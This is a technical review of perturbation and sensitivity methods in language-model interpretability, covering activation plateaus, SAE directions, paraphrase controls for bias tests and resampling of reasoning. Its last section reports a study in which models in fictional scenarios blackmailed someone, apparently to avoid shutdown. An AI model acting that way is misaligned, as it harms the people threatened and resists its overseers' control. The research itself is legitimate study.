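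| Direction | How it is made |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | every direction is equally likely |
| Towards an artificial activation | artificial activation minus the original |
| Towards a real activation | activation from another text minus the original |
| Artificial mixture | difference between two artificial activations |
| Real mixture | difference between two real activations, neither of them the original |

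A push towards another activation also removes part of the original. From (10, 0), a push of length 10 towards (0, 10) ends at about (2.9, 7.1), which removes 71% of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that pushes of this kind had more effect than mixtures. When they used mixtures, real and artificial activations gave nearly the same curve. Heimersheim then noted on the earlier post that he had become less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

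The flaw applies less clearly to the rotations in the earlier study. The formula removes the part of d that lies along a, so rotating by a given angle reduces the original activation by the same share in every direction. On the prompts that Heimersheim and Mendel plotted, the output still changed at smaller angles when the rotation was towards real activations. Lee and Heimersheim did not rerun their own comparison using rotations.

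#### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that these directions are the model's features. L0 is the average number of directions the SAE uses per activation.

Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along SAE directions that were inactive in the current text. Directions from every SAE they tested had more effect than isotropic random directions. Compared with artificial mixtures, some SAEs had more effect and some had less, and those with a lower L0 had larger effects. How strong the SAE directions seem therefore depends on the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and isotropic perturbations don't reflect this.

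The same change of baseline largely resolved an older puzzle. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction altered the predictions far more than a random change of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this for isotropic random changes, but at layer 6 the reconstruction altered the predictions about as much as an artificial mixture of equal length. The match was less close at some other layers.

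Lee and Heimersheim also tested "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions. At similar L0, the plain end-to-end version had the smallest effect of the three types, even though one would expect end-to-end directions to matter more to the output. They suspect that its directions are more isotropic, and they caution that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparing SAEs.

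### Rankings that change with size

Plateaus make it likely that a ranking of directions will depend on the perturbation size. Suppose that the response is 0.2s along direction A and 0.0001s³ along direction B:

| Perturbation size | Response along A | Response along B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |

The gradient is 0.2 for A and 0 for B, so a small-perturbation score ranks A first. Any test with a perturbation larger than 45 ranks B first.

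Some of the GPT-2 curves have this shape. Lee and Heimersheim scaled each SAE's error, the vector from an activation to its reconstruction, to many lengths. For end-to-end SAEs, the response stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. These SAEs have learned to make errors that have little effect on the model at short lengths, so a test limited to those lengths would miss the steep rise.

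Even two measures of where a plateau ends can disagree. Giglemiani and colleagues moved 1,000 activations towards each of several targets. Some were synthetic activations assembled from SAE directions that were about as common as those in the original. A more careful version also copied the angles between the directions. The table gives the average length at which the curve first departed from its initial slope by more than 10%, and the average length at which it was steepest:

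| Target | Curve begins to bend | Curve is steepest |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 12.1 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, matched in frequency and angles | 13.4 | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, matched in frequency only | 16.5 | 24.8 |
| Artificial activation from a normal distribution | 14.9 | 26.2 |

The order of the last two targets reverses. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the curves in the third row start steeper, so their slope has to change by more to differ from its initial value by 10%.

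The carefully constructed synthetic activations resembled real ones when used as the target of a perturbation, but had a much less pronounced plateau when used as the starting point. An activation is therefore more than a collection of SAE directions in plausible amounts.

### Are feature directions special?

A model may respond strongly to a perturbation in one direction merely because it is sensitive to any perturbation in that part of the space. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) look for a response specific to features. If a network suppresses noise but preserves features, it should respond more to a perturbation along one feature than to one of equal size split between two.

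Most of their candidate features are contrastive directions. To make one for gender, they took pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's, and averaged the differences over at least 30 pairs. They made 33 directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages. Of the 528 pairs of directions, they kept the 318 with little overlap.

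For each pair, they rotated the layer-2 activations of 30 short prompts towards one direction, towards the other, and towards mixtures of the two. They measured the response as the median, over the prompts, of the Euclidean distance at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this response exceeds a threshold, set at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. A single threshold for all directions had not worked because sensitivities varied too widely, by a factor of about 70 when they measured the response with KL divergence.

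Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, and α the angle for a mixture. The mixing angle φ runs from 0° for the first direction to 90° for the second. They fitted

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1,

where the exponent p describes how mixtures behave. If p = 2, the mixtures break the plateau at the same rescaled size as the pure directions, so neither pure direction is special. If p is greater than 2, mixtures need a larger push. As p grows without limit, each direction acquires its own independent threshold. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, measured by the sine of the angle:

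| p | Size of push needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| no limit | 1.41 |

The study compared contrastive directions with five other kinds. These include MELBO directions, which are found by searching for the largest downstream response, and three controls: principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most; isotropic random directions; and averaged differences between randomly paired activations.

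| Direction type | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Random difference | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Isotropic random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

Random differences are the strictest control because they differ from contrastive directions only in that the paired prompts share no concept. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The contrastive result held in all six models they tested (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). It also held with other layers, thresholds and distances, and when they added vectors instead of rotating, with mean values of p between 2.24 and 2.63.

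The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, dividing a push evenly between two features raises the size needed by less than 5%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. They support this with a toy network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The network's true features, which are known, gave p between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features gave 2.3 to 2.6.

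This check shows that the method can detect error correction and that misalignment lowers p. It is weaker evidence about the value of p in language models, because the toy network has two layers and an activation function, tanh³, that is flat near zero and so suppresses small inputs by design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the toy network's exact numbers. They also accept that plateaus might reflect some general robustness instead of error correction, though the difference between candidate features and controls would still need explaining.

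### From a strong response to use

Researchers often want to conclude that a model uses a direction because it responds strongly to pushes along it. The argument needs three premises:

1. Pushing activations along d changes the output more than equally large pushes along suitable comparison directions.
2. Activations differ along d from one real input to another.
3. The later layers respond to these natural differences as they do to the push.
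4. Therefore, differences along d help determine the model's output on real inputs.

An experiment like the one described above tests only the first premise, but it does show that the output depends causally on the activation's position along d for the contrasts and contexts tested.

The best support for the wider conclusion is that strong responses tend to be meaningful. MELBO selects directions only for causing a large downstream change and uses no labels, yet adding these directions to activations often changes the text in ways people can interpret. If large responses came only from disrupting the network, we would expect gibberish. Adding vectors in this way, called steering, can also combine concepts. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave Gemma-2-9B an unfinished sentence about meeting someone, the model described a man with no money for food when steered towards poverty, a woman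 with earrings when steered towards the feminine, and a homeless woman when steered towards both.

They add that interpretable steering along a direction is not enough to show that the direction is one of the model's features. Finlayson and colleagues' account of steering suggests why. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found separate flat regions for refusing and complying along a known refusal direction, and pushing one token's activation into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. On this account, a push works by moving the activation across a boundary between regions. Several different directions might cross the same boundary, so crossing it along one of them would not show that real prompts move the activation in that direction.

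The second premise fails if a direction never varies. Suppose that later layers compute u + 10v from two coordinates of the activation, and that u ranges from −2 to 2 on real prompts while v is always 0. The output is ten times as sensitive to v as to u, but every difference between real outputs comes from u. Mean ablation would correctly give v an effect of zero. Heimersheim and Mendel worried that an SAE might find a concept only because it is frequent in the data, so they wanted a test of SAE features that did not depend on a dataset. A perturbation test avoids that mistake but allows the opposite one, since it can detect a direction that no real input activates.

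Even if activations vary along d and a push along d changes the output, the natural variation along d may not affect the output. Suppose now that the later layers depend only on u, while real activations vary only along v, which is 1 for French text and −1 for English. Let d point halfway between the u and v axes. Activations then differ along d by language, and a push along d changes the output because part of the push is along u. But language has no effect on the output through this activation. Replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt in the other language would show this, because the output would stay the same.

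In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high exponent p and found directions that do not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p > 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

### Matching the size to what is removed

Equal length is one way to make perturbations comparable. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, instead let the size depend on the structure they want to remove. They study neurons in the MLPs of medical language models. Each neuron has a column of weights w, the vector that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Their edit, called a crush, keeps the sign of every weight but replaces its magnitude with the column's average:

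ŵ = sign(w) × mean(|w|).

For example, (4, −2, 1, −1) becomes (2, −2, 2, −2), and the magnitudes still sum to 8. The empirical margin sensitivity (EMS) of a neuron is the average amount by which crushing it lowers the logit difference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one.

The Euclidean size of the edit is √n × σ, where n is the number of weights in the column and σ is the standard deviation of their magnitudes. In the example it is 2.4, compared with 4.7 for zero ablation, which removes the whole column. Shreyas and colleagues prove that the crush is the smaller edit for any nonzero column. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the crush is about 60% as large as zero ablation. This comparison is algebraic, and they do not run zero ablation on the same neurons. The two edits also measure different things. A column such as (2, −2, 2, −2) has an EMS of exactly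 zero because the crush leaves it unchanged, however much the model's performance would drop without it.

EMS is only weakly correlated with the unevenness of a column's weights (rank correlation 0.15 to 0.24), even though more uneven columns receive larger edits. This largely rules out the concern that EMS simply ranks neurons by unevenness. A more basic problem is that the crush depends on the residual stream's coordinates, which researchers can rotate without changing the model's behaviour. For example, the crush leaves the column (2, −2) unchanged, but a 45° rotation can turn that column into (2.8, 0), which the crush changes to (1.4, 1.4). The same neuron could therefore get different scores in two models that behave identically, whereas zero ablation would have the same effect in both.

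Shreyas and colleagues used EMS with a set of exam questions called MedQA to find between 38 and 66 influential neurons in each of six medically trained models. When they replaced these neurons' activities with their averages, accuracy on MedQA fell in every model, by 6.2 to 28.4 percentage points. They did not compare this ablation with one of randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of the fall depends on which neurons they chose.

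On another benchmark, PubMedQA, the crush and ablation results seemed to conflict. In two of the models, crushing the chosen neurons one at a time raised the average margin on questions that the model had answered correctly. Ablating them together lowered accuracy by 0.4 points in one model and 3.3 in the other. The two tests used different edits, questions and outcome measures. The ablated sets also included neurons that help on PubMedQA, and Shreyas and colleagues did not ablate the harmful ones separately.

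## Separating a factor's effect from general sensitivity to rewording

An experimenter can change a patient's recorded gender in a table without altering any other column, but in a prompt this requires replacing words, such as "he" with "she". The new words may affect the model for reasons unrelated to gender, so if the answer changes, the model may have responded to the patient's gender or to the new wording.

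Epidemiologists use the term "treatment variation irrelevance" for the condition that every version of a treatment has the same effect. "Losing weight" fails this condition because a person can lose weight through exercise or through illness, which affect health very differently. Changing a patient's gender in a prompt can fail it too. An experimenter can write "female" instead of "male", change the pronouns, or replace "Mr" with "Mrs", and a language model may respond differently to each edit. In that case, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the factor with the words that express it.

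When an edit's effect may depend on its wording, the literature on causal inference suggests three possible remedies. A researcher can define the edit more narrowly, try many versions of it and check that the effect is stable, or look for conditions under which an average over versions is still meaningful. One form of the last remedy is to test whether the edit changes the output more than a harmless rewording would.

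### The length-matched paraphrase

The first test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, excluding those where gender is clinically relevant. One edit swapped the gender terms in each question. The other used a different language model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase one sentence of the original. The table shows how often two models changed their answers after each edit. The p-value is the probability that gender swaps would change answers more often than paraphrases by at least the observed margin if the two edits had equal effects.

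| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The smaller model changed its answer almost as often after a paraphrase as after a gender swap. The larger model was less sensitive to both edits, but responded somewhat more to gender swaps than to paraphrases. Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the same pattern.

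The comparison is fair only if the two edits are of similar size. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of a prompt's tokens, its flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore match each paraphrase to the edit it is compared with:

1. Calculate the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes the same share.
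3. Measure the result and try again, up to 50 times, until the two shares differ by no more than half a percentage point.
4. If every attempt fails, use the closest one that does not exceed the target.

For example, one prompt came from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezed. The gender swap changed one token, and so did the matched paraphrase, which replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

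They then compare the two edits prompt by prompt. For each prompt they compute

Δ = d(original, targeted edit) − d(original, paraphrase),

where d is the Jensen-Shannon or KL divergence between the model's outputs. A paired t-test checks whether the average Δ is greater than zero. Pairing helps because some prompts leave the model undecided, so that almost any edit has a large effect. Flip rate gives only one number per dataset, so for that measure they draw new samples of prompts from the dataset 1,000 times, with replacement, and count how often the excess disappears.

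### A medical benchmark reanalysed

MedPerturb is a benchmark of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated part of that study with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, adding the paraphrase control. The models answered three yes/no questions about whether the patient could manage at home, needed to visit a clinic, and needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing all gender markers, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations.

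With five measures of response, this made 120 tests, of which only 5 were significant after a correction for multiple testing. All 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender. The tests overlap heavily because the five measures score the same answers. The 5 significant results came from just 2 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model.

A weaker control compares each edit with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt. By that standard, 14 of the 24 combinations showed an effect, but 12 of the 14 did not exceed the paraphrase control. In those 12 cases, the edits affected the model, but not clearly through the factor they targeted. Yang and colleagues caution that the two controls use different statistics, which may explain part of the gap.

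They tested whether their method could detect an effect by swapping the gender terms and asking, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far more often than after a paraphrase. This shows that the method can detect a large effect, but provides little evidence that it can detect small ones.

### Signed and unsigned responses

All the divergences in these tests ignore the direction of a change. This can hide a consistent shift. Suppose that paraphrasing raises the log-odds of "yes" by 2 in half the cases and lowers them by 2 in the other half. A gender swap has the same erratic effect, plus a constant shift of +0.5:

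| | Paraphrase | Gender swap |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in log-odds | +2 or −2 | +2.5 or −1.5 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 2 | 2 |
| Average with the sign | 0 | +0.5 |

Ignoring the signs of the changes makes the two edits look identical, and it gives the paraphrase a large average response even though its changes cancel out. Squaring the changes barely separates the edits, because the average square is 4 for the paraphrase and 4.25 for the other edit.

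Signed regression looks for the consistent part. Yang and colleagues fit

Δᵢ = βdᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is now the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the remaining noise. With this coding, the least-squares estimate of β is the average of dᵢΔᵢ. If equal numbers of edits go in each direction, any effect that editing has regardless of direction cancels out.

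They applied this to 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B which profession each person had. The estimates of β were −0.52 and −0.49, so swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. Yet the flip rate was only 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. For a biography at even odds, the same shift would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

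Sample size also affected whether a measure showed a significant effect. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the divergences and the regression showed one for Qwen3-8B, but flip rate no longer did (p = 0.093).

Yang and colleagues also measured the power of the distances, meaning how often each detects a real effect. They added random shifts of known size to the models' actual log-odds on MedPerturb. Jensen-Shannon and KL divergence detected moderate effects reliably. Flip rate and two measures of agreement between answers, mutual information and the phi coefficient, stayed near the 5% detection rate expected by chance. When 99 of 100 answers were "yes", mutual information and the phi coefficient detected nothing at any effect size.

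The simulated shifts averaged zero, however, so they made the responses more spread out without moving them in a consistent direction. Unsigned divergences detect this kind of effect best. The simulation therefore supports using divergences instead of flip rates, but does not show that divergences can detect a small consistent bias.

This limitation affects Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes/no decisions about people. Changing a person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average in Llama-3.1-70B. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age exceeded the paraphrase control, but those tests ignored the direction of each shift. They did not use the regression because every change started from the same reference profile, so no change had a counterpart in the opposite direction. They could still have compared the average signed shift with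 that of the paraphrases. Without that comparison, the result does not rule out a consistent racial bias.

### Objections to the paraphrase control

A paraphrase may change the meaning. For the patient whose arms hurt, the colourful edit was so long that GPT-5.2 had to expand the original message greatly to match it. In doing so, it added new medical information, that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases can do this, and point out that it makes the test conservative, since the targeted edit has to exceed a larger background response. The problem mainly affects the style edits. For targets above 20% of tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance, compared with 196 of 200 for the gender edits.

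A paraphrase can affect a model even when it keeps the content. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They interrupted each model partway through problems that all nine had solved, had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, and let the original model continue. They compared 100 of the paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was the same. Paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", and it lowered accuracy. But it rewrote all of the reasoning up to that point, while the other edits in the study, such as inserting a false fact, affected only one step. The effects of paraphrasing and the other edits may therefore differ partly because paraphrasing changed more text.

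Similar flip rates also do not show that gender has no effect. For the smaller model on MedQA, the gender edit flipped 0.8 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, and the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with a true difference between about 2 points fewer flips and 3 points more. The two edits may also have changed the answers to different questions, or pushed them in different directions. Yang and colleagues accept that a null result means only that they could not distinguish the edit from the control. Their result undermines the claim that this model is especially sensitive to gender, but it is not evidence that the model treats men and women alike.

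Testing several wordings of the same gender change would help with both objections. If "female", "she" and "Mrs" all moved the output in the same direction, the shift would be unlikely to come from a quirk of one wording.

### Testing every word when outputs are random

Auditors may want to know which words in a prompt matter without choosing a factor in advance. Many commercial models return only text, and the text differs from run to run. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) address this problem in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* with a method they call distribution-based sensitivity analysis:

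1. Sample a set of answers to the original prompt. Their example code uses 40.
2. Replace one word with a close neighbour in meaning and sample another set.
3. Turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
4. Compare the two sets using the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within each set.
5. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an energy distance at least as large as the real one.
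6. Repeat with other substitutes for the word, and average the distances and p-values.

If two answers to the same prompt are 0.10 apart on average, and answers from different sets are also 0.10 apart, the energy distance is zero. If answers from different sets are 0.13 apart, the energy distance is 0.06. The method subtracts the ordinary variation between answers, which someone comparing only one answer from each set would mistake for an effect.

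Rauba and colleagues want to measure local sensitivity, but words cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, so they replace a word with the nearest available substitute, in practice a synonym suggested by GPT-4. They therefore measure the kind of response that Yang and colleagues treat as background. A diagnosis might depend entirely on the words "chest pain", but both words could still score low if the model treats "thoracic pain" the same way.

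In a clinical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues interpret as a sign of stability. Averaging the p-values across substitutes weakens that conclusion because it can hide a significant effect. If one substitute for a word has a p-value of 0.001 and another has 0.5, the average is about 0.25.

Word rankings also differed greatly between models. Rank correlations between pairs of seven models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the models have different sensitivities. Sampling noise could also produce low correlations, especially if few words have a detectable effect. Comparing two independent runs of the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

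### Sensitivity as a sign of uncertainty

Sensitivity scores can also describe the words that a model writes instead of those it reads. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add slight random noise to the embeddings of every token in a question and the model's written response. They repeat this 20 times and record how much the log-probability of each written token varies. For small noise with variance σ², the result is approximately

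σ² × (sum of the squared slopes with respect to all earlier embeddings).

A saliency map keeps these slopes separate to show which earlier tokens matter. The score adds them up, so it measures how unstable the written token is but not which earlier tokens it depends on.

In one logic puzzle, the model wrongly wrote that Claire was now "left midfielder". In one case, the noise lowered the probability of "left" from 77.3% to 69.6% and raised that of the correct word, "right", from 22.2% to 29.5%. Elsewhere, the model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 25.2%. The noise barely changed this probability, which was low because the model could phrase the sentence in several ways, not because it doubted the answer. The main alternatives, "After" and "Now", led to the same conclusion.

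Wen and colleagues tested whether the scores could locate a model's first mistake. In 300 flawed maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring 10% of sentences included the first wrong one 40% of the time. This rose to 45% when they chose the noise to make the response less probable, while the best competing method reached 27%. The scores were much worse at finding false claims in biographies, where a method that compares repeated answers did best. Wen and colleagues suggest that such claims often have little basis in the preceding text, so disturbing that text may not reveal them.

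### Following a changed answer through the network

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried to find out where harmless edits take effect inside a model. For *Fragile Reasoning*, they made 677 pairs of school maths problems by changing the characters' names or the format of numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model solved the original problem but not the edited one:

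| Model | Names changed | Number format changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates show how large the background response can be. A researcher who changed names to test these models for ethnic bias would see many answers change even if ethnicity had no effect.

Han and colleagues took 60 changed answers per model, reran each edited problem, and patched in activations from the original problem at the tokens that differed, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They conclude that the failures are localised in Llama and spread across many layers in the other two.

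The zero for Qwen is puzzling because no information has moved between tokens before the first layer, so restoring every changed token at that point would recreate the original prompt and therefore the original answer. One possible explanation is that "$5" and "5 dollars" can take up different numbers of tokens, which shifts the rest of the prompt and makes an exact patch difficult. Models divide text into tokens differently, so this could account for part of the contrast between them.

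Han and colleagues also set the attention or MLP output of each layer to zero, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 27 of the 60 cases for attention and 21 for MLPs in Mistral, and in 24 and 29 in Qwen. They infer that the removed component had contributed to the failure. But a case counted as restored if zeroing any one of about 30 layers worked, and on average only about one or two did. These models change their answers easily, so some of the successes may be accidental. Applying the same ablations to mistakes that no edit had caused would give a rate for comparison.

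### Editing a model's written reasoning

The sentences that a reasoning model writes become part of its own input. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured their influence in *Thought Anchors*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They chose one right and one wrong solution to each problem, with an average length of 144 sentences. For each sentence S, they did the following:

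1. Keep the text before S, and have the model write a new sentence and finish the solution 100 times.
2. Keep the text up to and including S, and have the model finish the solution 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard the solutions whose new sentence is too similar in meaning to S.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the final answers in the two sets.

The third step is the control. Without it, a sentence could seem unimportant just because the model kept restating it in different words. Yang and colleagues use edits that preserve meaning as a comparison, whereas Bogdan and colleagues exclude such edits from the test.

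The experiment still supports causal conclusions when solutions are selected by their new sentence. The model makes a fresh random draw for each token, and earlier draws can affect later ones only through the text. So among continuations of the same starting text, no hidden common cause could explain both the new sentence and the final answer.

In the resampling test, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had the most influence, and calculations had less. Calculations had the largest effect in a simpler test, where Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model before and after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately. The rankings differ because a model that has to answer immediately needs the result of a calculation, but a model that can continue will often do the same calculation later. As a further check, they blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time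 and measured the effect on later sentences. The results agreed only modestly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20.

A model can still express the same idea later if only one sentence is replaced. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until the idea no longer appeared in the reasoning. They studied fictional scenarios in which four models blackmailed someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. Removing statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Removing plans had a larger effect.

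The measure is harder to interpret causally than the earlier one because it selects solutions based on everything that follows the replacement. In a solution that never mentions a plan to blackmail, the model may have turned away from blackmail for some other reason, and the measure would attribute this to the missing plan. Resampling each time the idea returns causes less of this problem than discarding the solutions in which it returns.

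Macar and colleagues also tested whether inserting sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, would reduce blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other solutions had almost no effect. Sentences that the model itself had generated at that point, and that had the intended meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. They conclude that artificial edits can understate the influence of reasoning, since models often ignore or overwrite text that does not fit. But a sentence of doubt that the model writes itself may also give a specific reason or suggest an alternative. It is a compound edit too, so its larger effect may not come from the doubt alone.
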